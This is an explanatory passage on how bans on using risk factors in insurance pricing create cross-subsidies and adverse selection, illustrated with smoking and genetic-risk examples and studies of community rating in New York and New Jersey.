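When a law forbids insurers from using a risk factor, low-risk customers pay part of the cost of covering high-risk ones. Legislators may intend this transfer, which is known as cross-subsidy. In the earlier example, where 20% of customers smoke and everyone pays $1,200, each non-smoker pays $200 toward smokers' costs.

The price may not stay at $1,200, because customers know whether they smoke and a single price is a better deal for smokers than for non-smokers. If half of the non-smokers drop their policies, a third of the remaining customers smoke and the break-even price rises to $1,333. If three-quarters drop their policies, it rises to $1,500, which could lead more non-smokers to leave. This process is called adverse selection.

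Emily Oster and colleagues found strong evidence of adverse selection in a 2010 study of Huntington's disease, an inherited, fatal brain disorder. People who carried the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

The effect of a ban on other customers' prices depends on how common the trait is. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a gene that raises her yearly chance of dying from 1% to 5%. If carriers buy life insurance as often as everyone else, an insurer that charges everyone the same price has to charge about $1,004 a year for $100,000 of cover. That price rises to $1,020 if carriers are five times as likely to buy insurance, and to $1,098 if each also buys five times as much cover. A ban on using rare genetic results would therefore cost other customers much less than a ban on asking about smoking, unless carriers could buy very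 large policies.

Evidence is mixed on whether restricting how health insurers set premiums reduces coverage. In 1993 New York began requiring insurers to charge individuals and small employers the same premium regardless of age or health. In a 2002 study, Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared the state with Pennsylvania and Connecticut and found no sign that the rule had reduced coverage, though customers shifted towards managed-care plans. New Jersey introduced a similar rule for individual policies. Alan Monheit and colleagues reported in 2004 that enrolment in those policies had more than halved between 1995 and 2001, partly because more people could get insurance through their jobs.

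Adverse selection should be weaker for traits that insurers infer from data, because customers can respond only to risks they know about. Few people who buy heartburn tablets every week would suspect that the habit predicts an early death, so a ban on using it to set premiums would give them little reason to buy more life insurance. If the ban applied to every insurer, no competitor could attract customers without the habit by offering them $1,000 policies.
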